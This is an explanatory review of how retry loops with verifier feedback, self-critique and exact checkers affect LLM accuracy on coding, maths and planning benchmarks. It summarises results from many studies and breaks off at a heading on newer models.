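# When verifier feedback helps: model capability and the use of critiques and compiler errors in LLM retries

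## How a retry loop works and how to tell whether feedback helps

A retry loop is a way to get more reliable output from a large language model (LLM). Software checks each output and, if the check fails, prompts the model again, usually with some account of what went wrong. The component that checks the output is the verifier, which may be a compiler, a test suite, a proof checker or a second model. Engineers call it a guard when it controls whether a larger workflow may proceed. The software around the model is a retry wrapper, which leaves the model unchanged.

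A retry loop copies what programmers do when they run a draft, read the error and edit. An error message helps only if the model can use it, so there may be a capability threshold, a level of ability on a given task below which feedback brings no gain. Testing for such a threshold requires measuring what the feedback adds, which is difficult because the loop gives the model extra attempts as well as extra information.

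### One loop, step by step

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or nothing if there is none. The model's first attempt sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. The wrapper runs the tests, and one fails because the function returned 5 for the numbers 3, 5 and 5, when the right answer is 3. The wrapper puts the task, the failed program and this error message into a new prompt and asks for a corrected version. The model's second attempt removes duplicates before sorting. This version passes the first test but crashes on a list that holds only the number 7, so the wrapper sends back Python's message, "list index out of range". The third attempt checks the length of the list first, every test passes, and the loop stops.

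*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) ran almost exactly this procedure on seven models. Each new prompt contained the problem, the latest attempt and its error message, and the loop ended when an attempt passed or after five attempts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) instead kept all earlier drafts and the comments on them in the prompt. A new attempt is a repair if the model sees the failed attempt, and a fresh retry if it sees only the original prompt.

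A retry loop stops when an output passes the check, so the loop's results can be no more reliable than that check. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong output, but most test suites are not sound, because a wrong program can pass a handful of tests. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote its own tests. Among the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. On MBPP the loop often stopped on a wrong program, and GPT-4 scored 77.1% with the loop and 80.1% without it.

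### What the feedback can contain

For the failed first draft of the function above, a wrapper could send back any of these, roughly in order of how much information they hold:

- **Pass or fail:** the program is wrong.
- **An error message:** for 3, 5 and 5 the program returned 5, and the test expected 3.
- **The location of the error:** the fault is in the line that picks the next-to-last item.
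- **A critique,** which is a written account of the fault by a model or a person: sorting keeps duplicates, so the last two items can be equal.
- **The correct answer:** here, a working program.

The diagnostic is any feedback beyond pass or fail. Ranking types of feedback by how much information they carry is only roughly accurate, because a critique from a model can be mistaken, and it then carries less than a plain error message. Giving the correct answer as feedback is odd, since a system that already had the answer would not need the model. In the critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues classify experiments that rely on the correct answer as unrealistic.

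Models differ in how much they gain from more detailed feedback. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on translating C++ programs into Python and varied the feedback. Codex, the older model, got 80.4% right at first, 89.3% when told only that the translation was wrong, and 91.6% when the feedback included the test results. For GPT-4, the figures were 77.3%, 80.9% and 88.8%. Most of Codex's gain therefore came from being told that the translation was wrong, while most of GPT-4's came from the test results.

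### Three questions that papers run together

Someone who reports that feedback "works" could be answering any of three questions:

- Does the loop beat a single attempt?
- Does the diagnostic beat placebo feedback, meaning a message shaped like feedback that carries no information about the error, or the wrong information?
- Does repair beat a fresh retry at a matched budget, with the same number of attempts or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for both?

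İşcan (2026) observes in *Falsification, Not Exposure* that people tend to accept three assumptions together: that seeing the failed code helps, that evidence from running it helps further, and that a retry with this information beats fresh sampling. Kamoi and colleagues found similar confusion in research on self-correction. Papers often did not define which claim they were testing, and many that claimed to beat other methods did not include comparisons with strong ones.

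The answers can come apart completely within one experiment. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave 378 Python tasks to a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. Tasks that failed at the first attempt got up to eight retries, under several conditions:

| What the model saw at each retry | Tasks solved in the end |
|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% |
| The task alone (fresh retry) | 74.9% |
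| The task, the failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8% |
| The task, the failed program and the real test output | 68.8% |

Retrying with test output scores 12.2 points higher than a single attempt, but so does retrying with the placebo, and fresh retries gain 18.3 points. Verma attributes the shortfall to anchoring, the tendency of a model to reproduce a failed attempt it has just seen. This result comes from one small model and may not generalize. The warning about baselines applies to larger models too, since a paper with only the first and last rows of this table would have reported that error messages help.

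A good placebo takes care to build. Verma used a bare notice of failure, which is shorter than real test output and looks different. İşcan kept the failed program, the instruction, the template and the number of bullet points the same and replaced only the facts from the test run with generic text, but the two messages could still differ in length and wording. For computer-checked mathematical proofs, Li and Li (2026) used real error messages from other problems in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. In one version, they matched the messages by type of error and approximate length. Madaan and colleagues made a cruder comparison in 2023. In a code-optimisation task, ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of the programs with specific critiques, 26.0% with generic advice such as "improve the efficiency", and 24.8% with no feedback. The gap between specific and generic feedback was much wider on rewriting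 text to reverse its sentiment, at 43.2% against 31.2%.

A diagnostic can beat a placebo even when repair is no better than starting over, because a repair prompt combines several elements. Li and Li separate an instruction to try again, a notice of failure, the failed attempt and the diagnostic. If seeing the failed attempt makes the model's next answer worse and the diagnostic only makes up for that harm, the diagnostic is useful within repair, but the model would still do as well or better starting over. Li and Li found this pattern in one of their two models.

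The comparison also depends on how budgets are matched. In Li and Li's longer runs, where each prompt carried a history of failures, a repair attempt by that model took about 9,100 input tokens on average, while a fresh attempt took 115. Two methods given 64 attempts each would therefore require the model to process very different amounts of text, so Li and Li repeated the comparison with equal token budgets.

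### What fresh attempts bring on their own

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task 30% of the time, five fresh attempts all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The model therefore reaches 83% in five attempts with no feedback except the verifier's decision to stop. A loop that adds error messages and raises the model from 30% to 80% in five attempts does slightly worse than five fresh attempts without them.

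The formula assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so the model has to vary its answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, Verma's model returned the same program every time, which would have made fresh retries useless, so Verma ran all retries at 0.8.

The formula also applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average score as p greatly overestimates how many problems retries will solve. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex and HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and reported that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With p = 0.288, the formula predicts practically 100% after a hundred samples, but the actual figure was 70.2%. Three of the paper's example problems, which Codex solved with probability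 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, show why. In five attempts, Codex would almost surely solve the first, and would solve the second 61% of the time and the third 2.5% of the time, an average of 54%. Applying the formula to their mean single-attempt success rate of 36% gives 89%.

To estimate pass@k, the Codex team drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. They then averaged the results over problems. Fresh retries have diminishing returns because the easy problems drop out and the ones with tiny p remain. A useful diagnostic would add the most on those remaining problems.

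### The share of failures repaired

Comparing models by their gain in success rate can hide differences in the share of failures they repair. Suppose one model solves 40 of 100 tasks at first and 50 after retries, and another goes from 85 to 95. Both gain ten points, but the weaker model repaired 17% of its 60 failures, while the stronger one repaired 67% of its 15. The share of failures repaired is the gain in success rate divided by the failure rate before the retries.

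Arimbur's results include a real pair of this kind. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repaired sixteen problems, a gain of 9.8 percentage points. Llama had failed 54 problems at the first attempt and Gemini 22, so Llama repaired 29.6% of its failures and Gemini 72.7%.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, it includes repairs that the extra attempts would have achieved without feedback. In Verma's experiment, the loop with test output repaired 28% of failures. By the same calculation, fresh retries repaired 42%. Second, the measure depends on why the first attempts failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at only 73.2% in Arimbur's runs, partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracts the code. Such failures may be easy to repair, and repairing them may be weak evidence of debugging skill.

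### The hopes of 2023

Three papers from March and April 2023 did much to raise expectations for the loop. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), one model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, which improved results by an average of about 20 points over seven tasks. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), the model writes itself a short lesson after each failure and keeps it for the next attempt. GPT-4 reached 91% on HumanEval this way, against 80% for a single attempt. In Self-Debug, the model explains its own code and reads the test results, which added up to 12 points. Self-Refine and Reflexion also reported that weaker models benefited little. In Self-Refine, Vicuna-13B often repeated its old output or invented a conversation, even when given correct feedback. Reflexion called self-correction "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models" after StarChat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval with and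 without the method. Self-Debug drew no such conclusion. Its weakest model, StarCoder, gained 6 points on MBPP, which the paper called significant.

StarCoder does look weaker by share of failures repaired, at 11% against 29% for GPT-4 with test results. But weaker models don't always gain less, even within the Reflexion paper. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, the older text-davinci-003 rose from 30% to 55% when it could search for information, while GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51%. The older model gained more points and repaired a larger share of its failures. The two clear failures are also hard to interpret. Vicuna had trouble following the format of the prompts, and in Reflexion's programming set-up the model writes its own tests, so StarChat-beta may have been working from bad feedback. Together, these results suggest a capability threshold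 but are weak evidence for one.

### What a model needs in order to use feedback

"Using feedback" probably covers at least four abilities, and a model may have some without the others.

It has to understand the message. Vicuna's trouble began here, or even earlier, with the instruction to revise.

The model has to find the cause of an error, which may lie far from where the error surfaced. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can receive an accurate error trace and still misidentify the cause. Madaan and colleagues examined cases in which Self-Refine had failed to improve an answer and found that the critique had put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them.

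It has to produce a fix. In another 61% of those failures the critique proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% did the model fail to carry out a good critique. The strong models of 2023 therefore usually had more trouble working out good advice than following it. Shinn and colleagues saw something similar when they tested GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. It solved 60% in one attempt, and still 60% when it could test and retry but did not first write down what had gone wrong. The tests caught the errors, but the edits did not reflect them. When GPT-4 wrote down what had gone wrong before retrying, it solved 68%.

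*Sequent-Prover* (2026) illustrates these abilities together. Its small model writes logic programs for Z3, a solver that checks them. After an error about an unknown constant, the trained model moved the constant's declaration above the line that first used it and changed nothing else. Before training, the model could use the language's vocabulary but tended to resubmit nearly the same program or make larger changes that did not help.

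Finally, a model sometimes has to abandon an approach that no local edit can fix. Shinn and colleagues encountered this problem on WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a requested product. The model showed no sign of improvement after four rounds of reflection, so they stopped the runs. A fresh retry does not require this ability, because the failed approach is no longer in the prompt.

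## Self-critique and exact checkers in reasoning and planning problems

A model can use feedback only after something has judged its answer wrong. A compiler or test suite makes that judgement for the model, but a model that reviews its own answers has to make it alone, and it can miss an error or "correct" an answer that was right. Reasoning and planning problems let researchers study judging an answer separately from using the judgement. They can have a model check itself, then replace the self-check with a program that checks perfectly and keep the rest of the loop the same.

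### Models that review their own answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper, found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered the question again with the review in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

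Earlier papers had reported gains on the same datasets. Huang and colleagues could reproduce them only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which raised GPT-4 to 97.5% on GSM8K. They also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a weak initial prompt. The task was to write text containing a list of required concepts, and the feedback prompt explained it more fully than the initial prompt did. With a clearer initial prompt, first drafts scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine's revisions lowered the score to 75.1%.

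Newer models lose less accuracy when they revise their own answers, but many still lose some. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, April 2026) tested seven models on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning. According to the formal definitions in an earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), each round gave the model the question, its latest answer and an instruction to refine that answer. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four lost accuracy, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, the latter by 6.2 points. General ability does not explain this order, since GPT-5 is stronger than o3-mini.

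Liu and Meng describe each round with two rates. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. In their data, the models that kept or raised their accuracy all had an EIR below 0.5%, and those that lost accuracy all had higher EIRs.

To test whether the losses came from revising correct answers into wrong ones, they changed the prompt so that the model verified its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's EIR fell from 2% to zero, and its loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. Models that already had a very low EIR hardly changed. Huang and colleagues had also seen prompt wording affect results in 2023. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when they asked it to report any serious problems with its answer, but only to 91.0% when they asked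 it to verify the answer and explain.

The gain of 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini corrected almost nothing, because when a round spoils no right answers, every correction adds to accuracy. A model that never changed its answers would also have an EIR of zero. The new prompt seems to have stopped GPT-4o-mini from acting on bad judgements without improving those judgements. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that a prompt can prevent the harm, but that real gains need a higher ECR, which probably takes training. They also tried adaptive self-consistency, a method that stops the loop early. It halted the harmful rounds, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

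### When another round raises accuracy

The two rates give an exact condition for when a round helps. Let Acc be the share of answers that are right before the round. Afterwards, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

new accuracy = Acc × (1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc) × ECR.

Subtracting Acc gives the change:

change = (1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR.

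The change is positive when

ECR / EIR > Acc / (1 − Acc).

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly, then revises its answers with an ECR of 20% and an EIR of 3%. It corrects 20 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 27 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.3%. The model is almost seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it would have to be more than nine times as likely for accuracy to rise, because it starts with nine right answers for every wrong one. If it started at 80% accuracy with the same two rates, it would correct 40 answers and spoil 24, and accuracy would rise to 81.6%.

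*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) independently derives the same condition and shows how quickly it becomes stricter as accuracy rises. At 75% accuracy, ECR has to be more than three times EIR. At 95%, it has to be more than nineteen times EIR, so a model that makes more than 5.3% of its right answers wrong loses accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one. The test is therefore harder for a strong model to pass than for a weak one with the same rates, which may partly explain why GPT-5 lost accuracy where o3-mini gained. The 0.5% threshold also applies only to the models Liu and Meng tested. At 95% accuracy, a model with an EIR of 0.5% still has to correct more than 9.5% of its errors.

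*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if ECR and EIR stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy converges on a fixed level. In the notation used here, that level is ECR / (ECR + EIR), which is 87% for the example above. Accuracy would rise towards 87% from a start of 60% and fall towards it from a start of 90%. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though. ECR probably falls over successive rounds, because the remaining errors are ones the model has already failed to correct.

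Papers that report only accuracy before and after a round of self-critique do not show how often the model corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Reitich illustrates this with the GPT-4 run on GSM8K, where the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. GPT-4 could have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none of its nine errors, or spoiled seventeen and corrected all nine.

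### How well models judge answers

The case for self-review rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantify this as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model gives five answers, three of them right, and its verifier accepts three, two of them right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. A verifier that accepts answers at random has an expected gap of zero. The model doesn't revise its answers in this procedure, so the gap measures judging alone.

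Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. For the smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, nearly every method of checking gave a gap of zero or less, even though the models solved some of the problems. They take this to mean that a model needs a minimum level of reasoning and instruction-following ability to judge its own answers. Above that minimum, the gap divided by the room left for improvement grew with the amount of computing power used in training.

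They also had models of different sizes judge each other's answers. In one version of the test on GSM8K, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model filtered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers and raised their accuracy by 24.9 points, but filtering its own answers raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. When the small model filtered the large model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

A weaker model's solutions can do far more damage when a stronger model reads them and answers again. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. It could solve most of the problems but often failed to recognize that Mistral's solution was wrong. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

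In newer models, the growth that Song and colleagues found seems to stop. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks with a similar measure. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. Those that solved more problems gained no more from judging their own answers than the others did, and were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One explanation, which Lu and colleagues favour, is that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a separate review repeats that check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The results of *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of self-correction methods, fit this explanation. The methods could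 raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but reasoning models gained little from them.

The gap between finding a right answer and recognising it was still large in 2026. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain sampled eight answers from GPT-5.4-mini for each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At least one answer was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model selected a right one for only 41.9%. Jain calculates that the model's selection achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Compared with the model's own selection, a stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Jain also reports that the gap widens as models get better at solving problems, but compares only two models.

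Models may fail to correct themselves partly because they don't start checking, even when they could. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how often a model leaves an error in its own output that it would correct in a user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. Because the benchmark plants the errors, its score reflects ECR and doesn't measure how often the same prompting might lead a model to abandon a right answer.

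### What an exact checker removes

If a checker accepts every correct answer, the loop ends as soon as the model gives one, so the model never revises a correct answer. EIR is therefore zero, and the change in accuracy is (1 − Acc) × ECR, which cannot be negative. In the example with 90% accuracy and an ECR of 20%, accuracy rises to 92% instead of falling to 89.3%.

A verifier that never rejects a right output ensures that the retry loop does no harm, even if it accepts some wrong outputs, as most test suites do. This property differs from soundness, which means never accepting a wrong output. An exact checker has both properties.

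Huang and colleagues used the correct answers as an exact checker, so no right answer could be changed to a wrong one. Reitich points out that this makes the GPT-4 result on GSM8K unambiguous. The number of right answers rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 corrected exactly four of its nine errors. But these corrections are weak evidence that it used its own reviews well, because fresh retries might have fixed the same errors.

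### GPT-4 with itself and with an exact checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, ran both kinds of loop on the same problems. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 100 problems from each of four sets:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** give each point in a network one of a few colours, so that no two connected points share a colour.
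- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with the names of actions and conditions replaced by unrelated words.

The researchers avoided multiple-choice questions, which a trivial program can solve by trying each option until one is accepted. In each feedback loop, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and its prompt contained all earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In the first version, GPT-4 also judged its own answers and wrote the critiques. In the others, an exact checker judged the answers and returned one of three levels of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. Finally, the researchers tested fresh retries, in which they kept the checker but removed all feedback and history, so that GPT-4 saw only the original prompt each time.

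| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges and criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Exact checker, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Exact checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Exact checker, all errors | not run | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Exact checker, prompt never changes, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
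| Exact checker, prompt never changes, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

GPT-4 was a poor judge in two of the four sets. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 95.8% of correct graph colourings and 97.1% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its overall accuracy was still 72.4% and 79.6% because most of the proposed solutions were wrong; rejecting everything would have scored 76.4% and 79.4%. A loop with such a judge discards nearly every correct answer, and the scores fell to 2% in graph colouring and zero in Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15.5% of correct plans, and self-review raised the score by 15 points.

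GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct Game of 24 answers even after doing the arithmetic correctly. Given correct expressions, it calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but accepted only 79.1%. Its written critiques of graph colouring answers often referred to connections that did not exist, and its critiques of plans misstated whether an action's conditions held.

Replacing GPT-4's judgement with an exact checker greatly improved scores on every task. The extra attempts alone did not produce this gain. When Stechly and colleagues took 15 answers and chose the most common one, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, almost the same as for a single attempt. GPT-4 produced right answers among its 15 attempts, but they were rarely the most common ones, so the checker was needed to identify them.

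### Why detailed errors added little

In three of the four sets, telling GPT-4 what was wrong helped no more than telling it only that something was wrong. The scores differed by a few points in either direction, which is within chance for 100 problems. Fresh retries did about as well in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and perhaps somewhat worse in Game of 24. They also cost much less, because their prompts do not grow. Increasing the number of fresh attempts to 25 gave the highest score in those three sets and still cost less than retrying with feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that a language model in such a system is best treated as a source of ideas.

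Blocksworld is an exception to this conclusion, because GPT-4 clearly did use the content of the feedback there. Telling it the first error raised its score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh retries. Stechly and colleagues describe the three levels of feedback as making very little difference, which understates a gap of 27 points.

Differences in the error messages probably explain part of the contrast. In Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 12 rules out that expression but gives little idea which one would equal 24. In graph colouring, recolouring one of two clashing vertices can cause a new clash elsewhere, so the repair may lie far from the reported error. Blocksworld errors often make the repair almost obvious. If the plan tries to lift a block that has another on top of it, the missing step is to move the upper block first.

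Mystery Blocksworld shows that this is not the whole explanation. Its problems have the same underlying structure as ordinary Blocksworld, and the checker's messages were just as exact. For example, the checker reported that the action "succumb" was invalid because it required a condition called "pain". When the prompt included the first error, GPT-4 repaired 78% of its failures in ordinary Blocksworld and 4% in the disguised version. The messages had the same logical content, and the main difference was whether GPT-4 could connect it to anything familiar. This is some of the better evidence for a capability threshold in using feedback, since GPT-4 solved 40% of the ordinary problems at the first attempt and 4% of the disguised ones. But the evidence comes from one 2023 model and one pair of problem sets, and it doesn't establish at what first-attempt success rate between 4% and 40% the messages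 start to help.

### A sliding-tile puzzle

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested newer models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The test used 50 random puzzles, ten at each of five difficulty levels, and the models could not run code. A program carried out each proposed sequence of moves and stopped at an illegal move or a repeated position.

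The prompts gave the models the puzzle rules, either alone or with three examples of step-by-step reasoning or of a simple search method. On the first attempt, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with the search examples and 22% with the reasoning examples. GPT-5-mini never solved more than 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with one of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

The model then got up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position it had reached. In the control condition, it saw this position as if it were a new puzzle. With specific feedback, it also learned why the previous attempt had failed, including which move was illegal. With suggestive feedback, it also learned how many moves the shortest solution would take. This number came from a search program that could solve the puzzle, so the hint used information from the solution,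 as do critiques written with access to the correct answer.

GPT-5-Thinking with the search examples and suggestive feedback reached 68%, repairing 54% of its failures. Each puzzle it solved took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens. Its score rose as the feedback became more detailed, so it seems to have made some use of the content. The extra attempts and saved progress also contributed, and they may explain all of Gemini's improvement with the rules alone. In that setting, Gemini went from one solved puzzle to nine (18%) in the control condition, and no kind of feedback raised its score further.

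More informative feedback sometimes lowered scores. With the reasoning examples, both GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini did steadily worse as the feedback became more detailed, and GPT-5-mini had its best result, also 18%, with no feedback. Each puzzle is worth two points, so chance may explain part of the decline, but both models' scores fell. GPT-5-Thinking improved with more detailed feedback under two of the prompts and got worse under the third, so the value of feedback depended on the rest of the prompt, even for one model on one task.

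Illegal moves had been a common cause of failure, so Schepanowski and Ling also tried giving the models a list of the legal moves at each step, along with the previous move, and asking for the best next one. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, and GPT-5-mini averaged nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle but made only about six moves' worth of progress. The list showed exactly which moves were legal but not which ones brought the solution nearer. The set-up probably also hurt performance, because a model that gives one move at a time and sees only the previous one has to plan afresh at every step.

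GPT-5-Thinking solved nothing in this last test but had solved 68% of the puzzles in a different format, which is a reason to interpret other zeros with care. Llama 3.1 8B's failure is harder to attribute to the format, because it solved nothing under any of the three prompts or any kind of feedback. Llama repaired 29.6% of its failures on HumanEval in Arimbur's experiment, so if it was below a threshold on the puzzle, that threshold depends on the task as much as on the model. The result does not show which ability was missing. Llama mostly failed by making illegal moves, and under one prompt it often gave no list of moves at all, so it may never have reached the point of using the feedback.

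## Repairing code from test errors: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and newer models

A failed test gives a model more information than the verdict "wrong", but less than the Blocksworld errors that made the repair almost obvious. It shows an input on which the program fails, but the model still has to find out why. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made the first major study of whether repairing code from such errors works better than using the same budget for fresh attempts. They also studied the critique of a failed program separately from the fix.

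### Repair at a matched budget

The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. The problems came from HumanEval and from a sample of 300 problems in APPS, a harder set that ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. The model first wrote several programs independently. If none passed the tests, the researchers gave it each failed program with its error message, and it wrote a short critique and a corrected program. Every program counted as one attempt, so ten first drafts with one repair each were compared with twenty fresh programs from the same model. All sampling used a temperature of 0.8.

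Repair did slightly better than fresh attempts in some settings and worse in others. The largest relative gains over fresh attempts were 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval and 8% for GPT-4 on APPS. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval, where its score was already near the maximum. On APPS, repair mostly matched or trailed fresh attempts for GPT-3.5 and Code Llama. Olausson and colleagues found the same trends when they measured budgets in generated tokens, which include the critiques but not the longer prompts that repair requires.

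The split between first drafts and repairs also mattered. On APPS, ten first drafts by GPT-4 with one repair each scored 5% higher than twenty fresh programs, while two first drafts with ten repairs each scored 3% lower than 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that more first drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to correct. An ordinary retry wrapper resembles the second arrangement because it writes one draft and uses the remaining attempts for repairs, although it repairs the latest version each time.

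First-attempt success did not predict where repair would help. GPT-3.5 did about equally well without repair on HumanEval and on the introductory APPS problems, but repair helped only on HumanEval. The benefit of repair grew with problem difficulty for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but shrank for Code Llama. The benefit is hard to predict partly because easier problems raise the success rates of both repairs and fresh attempts, so it depends on which rises more.

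### Replacing the critique

To find out what limited repair, Olausson and colleagues split it between two models. One read the task, the failed program and the error message, then wrote a critique. The other received the same material plus the critique and wrote the fix. The table gives the share of individual repairs that passed the tests.

| Fix written by | Critique written by | HumanEval | APPS |
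|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | 39.3% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | not reported | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4's critiques made Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval more than four times as likely to pass. Code Llama still wrote the code, so it must have been able to implement many fixes that it could not work out itself. With critiques from a stronger model, the weaker models also did better by repairing their code than by starting over, at every budget tested.

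GPT-4 still repaired code more successfully with human critiques than with its own. Sixteen people, nearly all graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 of its failed programs. Each program got two critiques from people and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each critique. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's critiques and 52.6% with the human ones. On the few competition problems, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. For one program, all 50 repairs failed with GPT-4's critiques and all 50 passed with the human ones.

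GPT-4's critiques were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, against 7 of 80 for the participants. In one task, the program had to name the election candidate with more votes than any other. GPT-4's program required more than half of all votes, so it announced a runoff when the leader had four votes out of eleven. Its critique proposed changing the comparison sign to accept exactly half as well, but four votes would still have been too few.

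These experiments are good evidence that diagnosis was the main bottleneck, because only the critique changed. But critiques can also include fixes. GPT-4 suggested a specific small change in 54 of its 80 critiques, so a weaker model that follows them may benefit from GPT-4's ability to solve the problem as well as from its diagnosis. The participants also had an advantage, since they saw the error message and GPT-4's two critiques before writing their own, and could run code and search online. But only two of their 80 explanations contained explicit code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying answers.

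On hard problems, the ability to write the fix also limited repair. On competition-level APPS problems, GPT-4's critiques raised GPT-3.5's repair rate from 1.5% to 3.3%, while GPT-4 repaired 8.6% of its own programs. The comparison is rough because the two models started with different failed programs, but it suggests that better critiques alone did not bring GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4's level. In the human study, no critique from anyone led to a successful repair on two of the tasks.

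### Seven newer models

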